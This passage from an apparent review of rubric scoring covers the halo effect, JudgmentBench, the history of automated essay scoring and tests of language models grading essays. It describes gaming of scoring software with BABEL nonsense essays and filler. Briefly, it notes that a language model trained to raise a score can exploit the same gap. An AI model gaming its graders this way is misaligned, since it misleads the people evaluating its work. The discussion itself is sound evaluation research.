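| Uses evidence | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Organisation | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Language | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Weighted sum (out of 100) | | 68 | 61 |
| At least 5 on every criterion? | | no | yes |

The weighted sum puts the polished essay ahead by 7 points. The polished essay fails under the conjunctive rule, while the plain essay passes. Sadler uses a similar case and says that good presentation is irrelevant once a piece of work has missed the task. He suspects that markers often apply such rules without noticing, which would explain some of the gaps between their holistic grades and their totals.

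A conjunctive rule can fail a strong essay. One that scored 10 for everything except a 4 for language would total 88 and still fail. A single wrong verdict can also change the result. If a grader gets each of ten yes-or-no criteria right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, an answer that meets all ten has only a 60% chance of passing. In a sum, the same errors would usually lower its score only slightly. This is a good reason to reserve the rule for essential criteria, such as a safe dose, and to add up the rest. Sadler also mentions a disjunctive rule, which awards a grade for reaching a high standard on just one criterion.

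People who want to keep a sum can at least measure how much compensation it allows. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* defines "failure score retention" as the share of the maximum score that an answer keeps if it meets every criterion except the core one that loses it the fewest points. In the paracetamol rubric from the first section, an answer that was perfect apart from the dose would keep 24 of 33 points, or 73%, if avoiding aspirin counts as 8 points. If the warning signs were core too, the figure would rise to 82%, since failing them loses only 6 points. The paper also compares the order of the weights with experts' ranking of the criteria by necessity. A rubric could pass that check and still let an answer that fails a core criterion keep too much of the score, because the check doesn't measure how large the weights are.

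There are also rules in between. *From Structure to Validity* (2026), which describes a method for generating rubrics, uses a "soft minimum" when it tests ways of splitting a broad criterion into narrower ones. For probabilities p that an answer satisfies each of n narrower criteria, the rule is:

score = (average of p^−8 over the n criteria)^(−1/8)

Raising a small probability to a large negative power gives a huge number, which dominates the average. Four probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 therefore produce a score of 0.24, close to the lowest of them, although their ordinary average is 0.73. A negative power closer to zero would bring the result nearer to that average, so the designer can choose how far high probabilities make up for a low one. Someone still has to decide how far is right for each kind of work, since experts would probably tolerate a clumsy paragraph in a long report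 but not one fatal dose.

### The halo effect

Graders' totals may agree with their holistic judgements because the criteria capture what the graders value, or because the overall impression shaped the component scores. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the second possibility, known as the halo effect, in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). Officers had rated their men separately on physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and the ratings were too closely correlated to be independent assessments.

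Some arithmetic shows how misleading the effect can be. Suppose a marker scores an essay on five criteria that have nothing to do with its overall quality. Each component score is the essay's true level on that criterion plus half of the marker's overall impression. Let the true levels and the impression all be independent, with a variance of 1. When the marker adds the five scores, the unrelated parts partly cancel, but the same half-impression enters five times. For k criteria and a halo of strength h, the total correlates with the overall impression at:

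correlation = k × h ÷ √(k + k² × h²)

With five criteria (k = 5) and h = 0.5, the correlation is .75, and with ten criteria it is .85. Without the halo, it would be zero. So a rubric made up entirely of irrelevant criteria could seem well validated, and adding more of them would raise the correlation further.

Sadler quotes a 1963 review of research on written composition, which noted that beginning markers often decide the total from their general impression and then divide it among the categories. He says other teachers score the criteria honestly, see that the total looks wrong and adjust the scores until it looks right, but seldom admit this to students or colleagues. In both cases the total matches the holistic judgement because the marker made it match, and the component scores are poor feedback for the student.

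The simplest precaution is to have one group of people score the criteria and another group judge the whole. Few studies of human graders do this.

### Graders who gave both kinds of score

*Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework* (Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick, 2026) uses four years of marks for undergraduate bioscience essays at the University of Sheffield. Two assessors marked each essay independently, using either a holistic description of the grades (a sample of 212) or an analytic one (62). Whichever description they used, every assessor gave both a holistic and an analytic score. The two scores did not differ significantly, regardless of the description used or the assessor's experience. Experienced assessors agreed better with the final grade than less experienced ones.

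This is reassuring for a department that wants to know whether switching methods would change its marks, but it is much weaker evidence that the parts add up to the whole. The same person produced both scores for each essay, so a halo effect or deliberate adjustment could have made the two scores agree. The methods could also disagree seriously about individual essays without differing significantly on average. If holistic marks of 55, 60 and 65 became analytic marks of 65, 60 and 55, the average difference would be zero, but the ranking would be reversed.

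Grant review provides far more data. Eblen and colleagues (2016), in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes for National Institutes of Health Peer-Reviewed Applications*, studied more than 123,700 applications for the standard research grant from the NIH, the US government's medical research agency. Reviewers scored each proposal on significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. They also scored its overall impact, which under the rules they were not to calculate from the other five scores. The score for approach, meaning the research plan, was the main predictor of overall impact, followed by significance.

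The NIH result supports part of the case for scoring by criteria, because the criterion scores clearly carry information about the overall score. It also suggests that reviewers implicitly weight the criteria very unequally. But the reviewers who scored the criteria also helped to set the overall score, so the analysis can't show whether they thought highly of a proposal because its research plan was good or marked the plan generously because they liked the proposal. Funding decisions don't settle this either, because they depend heavily on the overall score.

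Park and Han's small Korean study has no holistic marks, so we can't tell from it whether the readers would have preferred the machine-written essays as whole pieces. It does show that much of a group's lead in total score can come from criteria that nearly every piece in the group meets. Spelling and register supplied nearly half of the machine-written essays' lead. All 72 ratings of those essays reached the maximum for spelling, and 70 reached it for register. The students did better on creativity of content, but that reduced the lead by only 3.06 points.

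The machine-written essays outscored the student essays for every reader and under the alternative weightings that Park and Han tried. That fits Dawes's finding that weights often matter less than people expect, although here they changed the size of the gap considerably. The gap shrank from 24.75 points at elementary level to 8.63 at high school, as the student essays improved. This pattern is suggestive at best, because there were only two student essays at each level and readers were guessing each essay's author while they scored it.

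### JudgmentBench

A better design would collect the two kinds of judgement separately and compare each with a separate standard of quality. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attempted this in law with *JudgmentBench*. They rejected court outcomes as the standard because the facts or the law can decide a case regardless of how good the brief is. They had a language model write answers that were meant to differ in quality, then asked whether lawyers could recover the intended order by using rubrics or by comparing whole answers.

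The 30 tasks, 14 on litigation and 16 on transactions, came from Harvey, a legal AI company. One was to write counterarguments to a brief, and another was to write a checklist for closing a share purchase. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria, including deductions for invented or irrelevant material. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote the answers. It was told to aim for the same level (excellent, good or intermediate) in depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. It wrote 50 answers for each task and level.

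The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For any task, a lawyer either scored three answers with the rubric, one from each level, or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. No lawyer did both on the same task, so a halo effect couldn't carry over from one exercise to the other, although it could still affect the scores within the rubric. Yang and colleagues collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

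| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of pairs in the intended order (win rate) | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Comparisons did better on both measures and took about 40% as long. The difference in win rate was 0.127 (95% confidence interval 0.067 to 0.186). Guessing would give a win rate of 0.5, so the rubric totals did only slightly better than chance.

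The rank correlations make the gap look larger than it is for an individual lawyer. Each task has only three quality levels to put in order, so without ties the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.5. The correlations also come from pooled judgements, with about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If 17 judges each have a 66.9% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling produced a nearly perfect order from individual judgements that were only modestly accurate. It helped the rubrics much less, and their average scores put excellent above intermediate on only 57% of tasks. Averaging over more lawyers would make the scores more precise, but it wouldn't separate the levels if the rubric doesn't.

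The scores on single criteria help explain the weak result. When Yang and colleagues compared two answers from different levels on the same criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Between excellent and intermediate answers, the excellent one got more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. Removing the deductions barely changed the order of the lawyers' totals, so compensation was probably not the main problem. The criteria mostly didn't distinguish the answers, and no way of combining the scores can recover a difference that is missing from them.

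All eight model graders that Yang and colleagues tested also had higher win rates when they compared whole answers. Here are five of them, with the lawyers for reference.

| Grader | Win rate with comparisons | Win rate with rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.599 | 0.427 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.702 | 0.449 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.820 | 0.533 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.852 | 0.446 |
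| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.890 | 0.465 |

With rubrics, several models did worse than chance. For GPT-5.4, aggregation was a large part of the reason. The positive points it gave rose with the intended quality of the answers, from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but its deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, and cancelled the gain. When Yang and colleagues dropped the deductions, the share of tasks on which it scored excellent answers above intermediate ones rose from 37% to 83%. GPT-5.4's rankings of the levels also agreed only weakly with the lawyers' rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.200 with rubrics and 0.375 with comparisons. A model grader can therefore share the lawyers' preference for a method and still judge the answers differently.

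### How much JudgmentBench proves

The intended order reflects whether Opus 4.6 was asked for excellent, good or intermediate work, not an expert's judgement of the results. An experienced transactional lawyer did review the approach and considered the variation realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred the better of two neighbouring levels a little over two thirds of the time. But all six qualities moved together, whereas real legal work is often strong in one respect and weak in another. This favours any method based on a general impression. Yang and colleagues found a similar advantage for comparisons when they mixed the qualities, but only with model graders.

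The most experienced lawyers were also the least impressed by the answers meant to be excellent. Those with 20 or more years in practice preferred the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons, while those with three years or less did so in 74.6%. The senior group had only seven lawyers and the junior group three, so the difference could easily be chance. If it is real, the prompts may have produced the appearance of thoroughness more than the qualities senior lawyers look for.

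Length is the most serious problem. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a judge could get an almost perfect result by always picking the longer one. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent answers and replaced the weaker ones with new, longer answers. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs. They preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

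Yang and colleagues interpret these figures by supposing that length adds an amount L to the excellent answer's win rate when it is longer and takes away the same amount when it is shorter, while everything else adds Q:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' original advantage over chance. With length balanced, the model predicts a win rate of 57.0%, not far above the 54.2% that the rubrics achieved in the main study. The advantage of comparisons over rubrics could therefore be much smaller than it appears from the headline numbers. This doesn't establish that the methods are equally good, because the two figures come from different sets of comparisons and nobody has repeated the rubric scoring with the longer rivals.

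As with school essays, a preference for length may not be a bias, and the new, longer rivals in the follow-up may have been better than the ones they replaced. But if the extra length was mostly padding, it counts in the rubrics' favour that they didn't reward it.

The experiment also tested only the rubrics that Harvey supplied, which nobody had designed to separate these three levels. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the criteria corresponded to one of the six qualities in the prompts, but they mainly concerned completeness. A rubric with more criteria about judgement and nuance might have done better, if lawyers could apply such criteria consistently.

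### Choosing better criteria

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, try to improve rubrics by removing criteria that graders can't apply consistently. They have several judges, mostly language models, check many answers against each criterion, and count the answers on which all the judges agree. The criterion's "measurability" is then:

measurability = (answers with full agreement + 1) ÷ (answers checked + 2)

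The added numbers keep a criterion from looking perfect after only a few checks. A criterion on which all the judges agree for 9 answers out of 10 has a measurability of 0.83, and one on which they all agree for 8 has a measurability of 0.75. With the strictest threshold, 0.80, the method would keep the first and discard the second.

On the JudgmentBench tasks, this filter raised the agreement between the judges' majority verdicts and human labels from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. The gain is substantial, but it is for verdicts on single criteria, and part of it comes from dropping criteria that are hard to judge. Measurability was also a poor predictor of which criteria the judges and humans would agree on, with a correlation of only .127 on these tasks. Models can agree with one another and still make the same mistakes. Here they marked criteria as met 55.6% to 62.9% of the time, compared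 with 47.1% in the human labels.

The totals still separated the answers poorly. Average scores for the three quality levels were in the right order but very close, at 0.574, 0.583 and 0.612. Chen and colleagues describe the ordering within individual tasks as weak, and their statistical model separated only 9.81% of the pairs of answers. They also acknowledge that experts may not endorse a criterion just because it is judged consistently, and that filtering can't add a quality that no candidate criterion covers. Filtering may also remove valued qualities, such as the creativity and natural phrasing on which the Korean readers agreed little.

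Rubric totals did much better when Chen and colleagues ranked whole AI systems on financial research tasks. The totals correlated at .88 with a human reference ranking, whether the scoring scheme was tailored to each type of task or was simply yes-or-no. The choice of weights again hardly mattered, as Dawes would have expected. But this comparison was far easier, because each system's total drew on many tasks and the scores ran from under 1% to 95%. A rubric that can rank systems so far apart still may not predict which of two good legal memos a lawyer would prefer.

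## What did essay-scoring software measure before language models?

Ellis Page, an educational psychologist who had taught English in schools, began Project Essay Grade (PEG) at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. He wanted a computer to predict the holistic marks teachers would give pupils' essays. No program at the time could understand an essay, so he looked for features a computer could count that correlated with high marks.

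Page coined two words in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967) to distinguish what readers value from what a computer can count. A "trin" is an intrinsic quality that readers care about, such as apt word choice. A "prox" is a measurable stand-in for a trin, such as the proportion of words that don't appear on a list of common ones.

At least four teachers independently judged the overall quality of 272 essays by American pupils in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays on to punched cards, and a program counted 30 proxes in each. Page then used multiple regression to join the proxes to the teachers' marks:

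predicted mark = a + b(1) × x(1) + b(2) × x(2) + … + b(30) × x(30)

Each x is the value of a prox, each b is its weight, and a is a constant. Regression finds the weights that minimize the average squared difference between the predicted and actual marks. The result is a weighted sum, like a rubric total, but nobody has to justify the weights. Here are some of the proxes and their correlations with the teachers' marks.

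| Prox | Correlation with marks |
|---|---|
| Variation in word length | .53 |
| Average word length | .51 |
| Number of commas | .34 |
| Length of essay in words | .32 |
| Average sentence length | .04 |
| Number of spelling errors | −.21 |
| Number of apostrophes | −.23 |
| Number of common words | −.48 |

Together, the 30 proxes correlated at .71 with the teachers' combined marks. Regression with so many proxes can fit chance patterns in the sample, so Page also applied weights from one set of essays to 138 essays by other pupils. He printed the correlations among five judges of these essays (four teachers and the computer) and invited readers to guess which was the computer. The correlations ranged from .44 to .61, and the computer's did not stand out. By May 1967, the multiple correlation had risen to about .77, and Page claimed that his newest programs did better than an individual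 expert teacher.

That claim is less impressive than it sounds, because a program's consistency alone gives it an advantage over a second teacher, whose scoring varies from day to day. Page also acknowledged that his programs largely ignored word order. Shuffling the words within every sentence would make an essay unreadable but leave its length, word lengths and number of spelling errors unchanged.

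Critics told Page that a computer might grade mechanics but could never grade originality. He therefore had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on ideas, organisation, style, mechanics and creativity, with eight teachers rating each essay, and used the same 30 proxes, including word length and punctuation, to predict each trait. The proxes predicted creativity better than they predicted mechanics. After corrections for the number of proxes and the unreliability of the ratings, the correlation was .78 for creativity, .69 for mechanics and .64 for organisation.

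Page took this as an answer to his critics, but there are other explanations. Pupils who write inventively often have large vocabularies. The same teachers rated all five traits, so a halo effect could have tied their creativity ratings to qualities that were easier to count. The program could predict which essays teachers would call creative without being able to recognise an original idea.

### E-rater

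Preparing essays for a 1960s computer was expensive, and Page largely set the project aside for about two decades. Education Week (1995) describes its revival. Researchers obtained 1,314 essays from a teacher-licensing test and tuned the program on 1,014 of them. Page said the aim was still to measure the trins, but that "the 'proxes' do a good job". Competing programs soon appeared, some with hundreds of undisclosed features. In February 1999, the Educational Testing Service (ETS) began using its own program, e-rater, to score essays for the GMAT, a business school admission test.

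Ben-Simon and Bennett, in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, criticised essay-scoring systems for using features that seldom had a theoretical link to good writing. Developers usually fitted a separate regression for each essay topic, so the features and their weights could differ between topics. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) presents a version of e-rater that partly addresses this criticism. It uses ten features, and one set of weights can serve every topic in a test.

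| Feature | What the software calculates |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style (four features) | Rate of detected errors or weaknesses per word |
| Organisation | How far the essay falls short of a five-paragraph model |
| Development | Average length of the parts of the essay |
| Vocabulary | How rare the words are |
| Word length | Average number of characters per word |
| Topic vocabulary (two features) | Similarity of the words to those in essays with known marks |

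To score organisation, the software labels stretches of text as introductory material, thesis, main point, supporting idea or conclusion. It checks for an introduction, three main points with support for each, and a conclusion. The score falls if any of these is missing, but a fourth main point adds nothing. The software learned to assign the labels from essays that people had annotated, so it can find a sentence that looks like support for a point but may not actually support it.

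To combine the features, e-rater first converts each into a standard score z, which is its distance from the average in standard deviations. It then calculates:

mark = m + s × (w(1) × z(1) + … + w(10) × z(10)) ÷ d

The weights w add up to 1. The values m and s are the mean and standard deviation of a human reader's marks on the training essays, and d is the standard deviation of the weighted sum. The last step therefore gives the program's marks the same mean and spread as the reader's. Experts can choose the weights, or regression can set them. A fixed set of weights worked about as well as weights fitted to each test, much as Dawes would have predicted.

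Organisation and development generally had the largest weights, while the two topic-vocabulary features together averaged only 15%. Attali and Burstein tried to keep the features relatively independent of essay length, for instance by dividing the number of errors by the number of words. But length still influenced the mark through the two heaviest features, because organisation depended on the number of parts in an essay and development on their average length. Multiplying the two gives the length of the essay, so a student can't do well on both in a very short essay.

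### What agreement with readers could show

Attali and Burstein compared e-rater with human readers on more than 25,000 essays by school pupils, GMAT candidates and learners of English. Two readers had marked each essay. E-rater agreed with the second reader at least as well as the first reader did on every test except one GMAT task, in which candidates had to criticise a flawed argument. E-rater did only slightly worse there, but the quality of the reasoning should matter a great deal in that task.

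They did not think such agreement was enough to validate the software. Other researchers had often found that a program that considered only essay length could agree with readers almost as well as readers agreed with each other. "Clearly, such a system is not valid," they wrote. Length predicts marks better in some assessments than in others, and in Page's study its correlation with the marks was only .32.

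A program can agree with a reader more closely than another reader does, contrary to what Attali and Burstein argued.

Their stronger evidence came from almost 2,000 pupils who had each written two essays on different topics. The correlation between a pupil's two marks was .59 for e-rater and .58 for the average of two readers, so the program was as consistent across topics as a pair of readers. The correlation between e-rater's marks on one essay and readers' marks on the other was .97 after correction for unreliability, and they concluded that e-rater and the readers were measuring virtually the same construct.

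A correlation of .97 is good evidence that e-rater and human readers would rank these pupils in nearly the same order. But Attali and Burstein also cite a 1979 study in which 234 students did some writing and took a multiple-choice test of written English. The multiple-choice test required no writing, yet its scores correlated at .90 with the marks for actual writing, after the same kind of correction. People who can spot a faulty sentence usually write better essays too, so a test of one skill can rank them on the other. That ranking would become less accurate if schools drilled pupils in multiple-choice questions instead of writing.

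### Rules for accepting a scoring program

By 2012, ETS had formal guidelines for deciding when to use a scoring program. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) calls for five kinds of evidence, one of which is agreement with human readers. The software must also suit the purpose of the test and work across different tasks and versions of it, and its scores must relate sensibly to independent measures. Testers should also examine the consequences for test takers, including particular groups.

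The framework's numerical thresholds became widely used rules of thumb. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) summarises them.

| Measure | Acceptable value |
|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa or correlation between program and reader | .70 or higher |
| Drop in kappa from reader–reader to program–reader | Less than .10 |
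| Difference between the program's and reader's mean marks | Less than .15 standard deviations |

The threshold is .70 because its square is about .50, which means the program's marks account for roughly half of the variance in the reader's. How demanding this is depends on how closely readers agree with each other. If two readers correlate at .50, even a perfect program could reach only .71. If two readers have a kappa of .90, .70 would be a poor result, and the second rule raises the requirement to just over .80. The third rule rules out a program that ranks essays well but marks them consistently too high. In Attali and Burstein's data, where the standard deviation was 1.31 marks, this rule would allow the means to differ by just under 0.2 marks.

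A small difference in the overall mean can hide larger differences that cancel out. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, investigated notable gaps between e-rater's and readers' average marks for some demographic groups on the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. Attali and Burstein describe other research in which Asian candidates in an English test scored higher than other candidates on organisation but lower on grammar, usage and mechanics. The weights given to these features therefore affect how the groups compare.

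### The Hewlett competition

The best-known comparison of programs and human readers came from a 2012 competition sponsored by the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. Nine testing companies and other vendors scored eight sets of essays from school tests in six American states. The sets contained 22,029 essays, of which 4,343 were used for the final test. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner reported the results and concluded that the programs could produce scores similar to human scores. Shermis's university described "virtually identical levels of accuracy" in a press release.

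Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, argues that Shermis and Hamner's comparison of scoring programs with human readers favoured the programs. They measured the readers' reliability by comparing one reader with the other, but they compared the programs with a "resolved score", which in four of the eight sets was the higher of the two readers' marks.

If two readers are each equally likely to give an essay a 3 or a 4, they will agree half the time. The resolved score, which is the higher of their marks, will be 4 three times out of four. A program that always gives such essays a 4 will therefore match the resolved score 75% of the time, but a single reader's mark only 50% of the time. Most essays aren't this evenly balanced, but the programs do seem to have learned to predict the higher mark. In one set, the readers' mean marks were 2.31 and 2.35, the mean resolved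 score was 2.51, and the programs' means ranged from 2.44 to 2.54.

Perelman makes a strong case against the comparison, but he doesn't prove that the human readers were better than the software. He finds that the readers clearly did better on exact agreement in the essay sets where the final score wasn't simply the higher mark. The results for quadratic weighted kappa were mixed and didn't follow the pattern expected from his explanation. Shermis and Hamner ran no significance tests, and Perelman calls the evidence that the readers did better inconclusive.

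Perelman also objects to what the competition counted as an essay. Responses in five of the sets averaged fewer than 175 words, and readers marked four of the sets only for understanding of a text. One question asked about the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building, and the marking notes listed acceptable answers, such as flammable gases and violent air currents. Perelman thought he could write a program that scored these responses well by counting key phrases, using what he remembered from a programming class he took in 1967. Agreement on such a task is weak evidence that software can judge an argument over several pages. The organisers had also removed the paragraph breaks, although that would have made scoring harder for the programs too.

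Length was central to Perelman's wider argument. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, he uses Attali and Burstein's point about programs that consider only length to argue that matching readers' scores can't justify automated scoring. Readers' marks can follow length closely, as he found with the SAT samples in 2005, and a program fitted to those marks will reward length whether or not the readers meant to.

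The competition's training essays became public, and researchers used them to develop neural scorers. These neural networks take in the text as a sequence of words and learn which patterns predict the marks, rather than using a list of hand-made features. Unlike PEG, they can use word order, and the best networks often agreed with readers more closely than the readers agreed with each other. But nobody can look up how such a network measures organisation, so it is harder to tell whether it relies on a stand-in. Language models, which came next, can also be sensitive to length and style.

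### Writing for the machine

All of these agreement figures came from essays by people who were mostly trying to write well. ETS also wanted to know how e-rater would handle essays written to trick it. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited people to write essays that an early version of the software would mark higher or lower than they deserved. Human readers marked the same essays for comparison. The writers were better at getting marks that were too high than too low, and Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater could fail if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes test.

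In 2014, Perelman and students from MIT and Harvard built the BABEL Generator (Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language), which produces fluent-looking essays that make no sense. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* reports that several scoring programs gave these essays high scores. Perelman designed the generator to show that students could be rewarded for inserting the right proxies for quality into any paper, however incoherent.

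This could work on software like e-rater V.2 because an essay does not have to mean anything to score well on its features. Long, rare words raise two of the feature scores, and grammatical sentences keep the error rates low. Adding sentences that resemble main points or supporting ideas raises the organisation score, and making them longer raises the development score.

Defenders of the software can fairly reply that candidates hardly ever submit pure nonsense like the BABEL essays, and that someone who can produce long, grammatical, well-spelled sentences in an exam probably writes quite well. This defence is weaker when a student writes an ordinary essay and then adds a few paragraphs of impressive-sounding filler.

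Standard agreement checks could miss such students. Suppose a program and a reader have the same mean and spread of marks, and their kappa is .80, the same as between two readers. Now a random 5% of candidates learn a trick that adds two standard deviations to the program's mark, which would be about 2.6 marks on e-rater's six-point scale, without changing the reader's. The kappa falls only to .73 and the program's mean rises by 0.10 standard deviations, so the program still meets all three numerical rules.

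If everyone learns the trick, the program's mean rises by two standard deviations and the problem is obvious. But if the testers rescale the marks to match the readers' mean, as e-rater's last step would, the agreement looks as good as before, even though students have spent their time learning to write filler. A high correlation on ordinary essays shows that the proxes and the trins vary together while writers have no particular reason to separate them. The same problem can arise when a developer trains a language model to raise a score.

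### How the testing companies responded

One response was to screen for odd essays. In 2006, e-rater already flagged anomalous essays and left them unscored, and ETS researchers were working on detecting essays that candidates had memorised for another topic. Later versions could flag the kinds of essay produced in the 2001 challenge, according to *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014). In 2018, ETS researchers described another filter that could identify BABEL essays.

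These filters are useful, but each targets a kind of essay that somebody has already noticed. Software can learn to recognise the regularities in BABEL's output, but filler that a student mixes into a genuine essay is much harder to separate from clumsy but honest writing. A stricter filter would flag more honest writers.

The other response was to keep a human reader. ETS acknowledges that readers can judge the quality of an argument and whether its claims are true, but they are expensive to recruit, train and monitor. More than 655,000 people took the GRE in 2012 and wrote two essays each, so a second reader for every essay would have added about 1.3 million readings. On the GMAT, e-rater replaced the second reader, and another person resolved differences of more than one mark. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes a "check score"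 arrangement for the GRE, in which e-rater's mark is used to check the reader's. If the two are close, the reader's mark stands; otherwise, a second person reads the essay.

The effect of filler on a candidate's score depends on how the test combines the program's mark with the reader's. Suppose filler raises the program's mark from 3 to 4 while the reader gives the essay a 3. If the test averages the two marks, the candidate gains half a mark, and the one-mark gap is too small to bring in another reader. If the test uses the program's mark only to check the reader's, the candidate gets a 3.

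Texas has gone further in letting software score on its own. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* (2024) describes a system for its state school tests that sends a response to a human scorer if the program has low confidence in its mark or the response looks unusual. This requires far less human reading than having a person score every essay, but it depends on the software detecting its own likely mistakes. An essay written to imitate the features the program rewards may get a high-confidence mark and so not be sent to a human scorer.

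Having a person read every essay is the better protection against nonsense. It helps less against padding that also impresses human readers, because the reader and the program may then agree on a mark that is too high.

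## Do language models grade essays as human readers do?

E-rater and the programs in the Hewlett competition were trained on essays that people had already marked. A language model can mark an essay given only the text and a rubric, so any agreement with human readers has to come from what its general training captured about writing. In 2026, researchers tested this on school and university essays and found agreement ranging from fairly good to almost none.

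### School essays

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on grading nearly 40,000 essays from three public collections. The largest collection has 24,728 persuasive essays by American pupils, each with a holistic mark from 1 to 6. When the prompt included the full marking guide, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reached a quadratic weighted kappa of .60 with the human marks, and its average mark was 0.05 below the human average. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B reached a kappa of .30.

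The other two collections have component scores, and agreement on these was mostly lower. In one, people scored essays by English learners on six traits from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1 70B had a kappa of .57 for cohesion but only .20 for grammar, which it scored about one mark lower than the human raters did. It was just as harsh on conventions such as spelling and punctuation. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters forgive such errors if the message is clear. They also point out that their prompt didn't describe the writers, so the models may have held learners to the standard of native speakers.

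A low kappa can mean several things, because the statistic combines disagreements about the order of the essays, the spread of the marks and their average level. From the definition of kappa, one can derive:

kappa = 2 × r × s(H) × s(M) ÷ (s(H)² + s(M)² + d²)

Here r is the correlation between the human and model marks, s(H) and s(M) are their standard deviations, and d is the difference between their averages. For grammar, the published values are s(H) = 0.69, s(M) = 0.54 and d = −1.04, so a kappa of .20 implies a correlation of about .50. Adding 1.04 to each of the model's grammar scores would raise kappa to about .49. The same correction for cohesion raises it only from .57 to .58. The model therefore ranked essays on grammar nearly as well as on cohesion, but it marked grammar much more strictly than the human raters did.

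Kucia and colleagues recommend correcting such biases with a small set of essays that people have marked. They found that five essays were often sufficient to detect a bias in grammar scores, though measuring it precisely would take more. The correction does not help when a model ranks essays in the wrong order. In the third collection, the model's average score for content was already nearly right, but its kappa was only .39.

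In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) tested six GPT and Llama models on two of the Hewlett essay sets and on essays by university students learning English. On the Hewlett essays, the kappa between two human raters was .72, but no model reached .30 with the human marks. The highest kappa between a model and the human marks on the learners' essays was .34.

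The models in the two studies were about equally good at ordering essays. Llama 3's marks on one of the Hewlett sets correlated at .57 with the human marks, and the figures from Kucia and colleagues imply a correlation of about .61 for Llama 3.1 on the large American collection. But Llama 3's kappa was much lower because its marks were too high or too low on average, had the wrong spread, or both. If the spreads were equal, the averages would have to differ by more than 1.3 standard deviations to lower kappa from .57 to .30.

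Mathew and colleagues read some of the essays on which models and people disagreed most. Many that people marked low were short and undeveloped but readable, and the models gave them credit for addressing the question. A grammar checker found at least one error in every essay with the top human mark, and the models tended to mention these errors in their feedback and give a lower mark. The researchers think that readers tolerate small mistakes in a well-developed essay, but say they can't test this with the available data.

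The models also differed in what their marks seemed to depend on. Mathew and colleagues counted praise and criticism of each trait in the models' written feedback and used the counts to predict the marks. For GPT-3.5, criticism of conventions, style and organisation influenced the predictions most, while for GPT-4.1 it was praise for ideas. Feedback with more praise generally came with higher marks, but this only shows that the models' comments and marks are consistent with each other.

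Essay length correlated less strongly with Llama 3.1 70B's marks than with human marks in the large American collection (.47 against .71), but more strongly in the learners' essays (.33 against .18).

### University essays

The largest of the university studies is *AI in University Assessment* (2026), by OpRaise, a project led from the University of Cambridge. It used 761 psychology essays from 125 student volunteers at three British universities. The human marks were the official ones, awarded between 2022 and 2025. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash also marked the essays, and the main results are for a weighted average of their marks.

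| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average difference (marks out of 100) | Quadratic weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | .61 | .65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | .42 | .50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | .33 | .36 |

OpRaise considers the Cambridge kappa close to what two human markers would achieve, but it had no second set of human marks for these essays. The figures may also slightly overstate the models' performance, because the researchers picked the best prompt for each model using 153 of the essays and then included those essays in the final analysis.

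The models were very consistent. When they re-marked 100 essays over five days, Gemini and Claude gave identical marks at least 98% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 84% of the time. The three models also agreed with each other much more than with the human markers. Averaging their marks therefore can't cancel errors as well as averaging human readers' marks does, because the models share much of their error.

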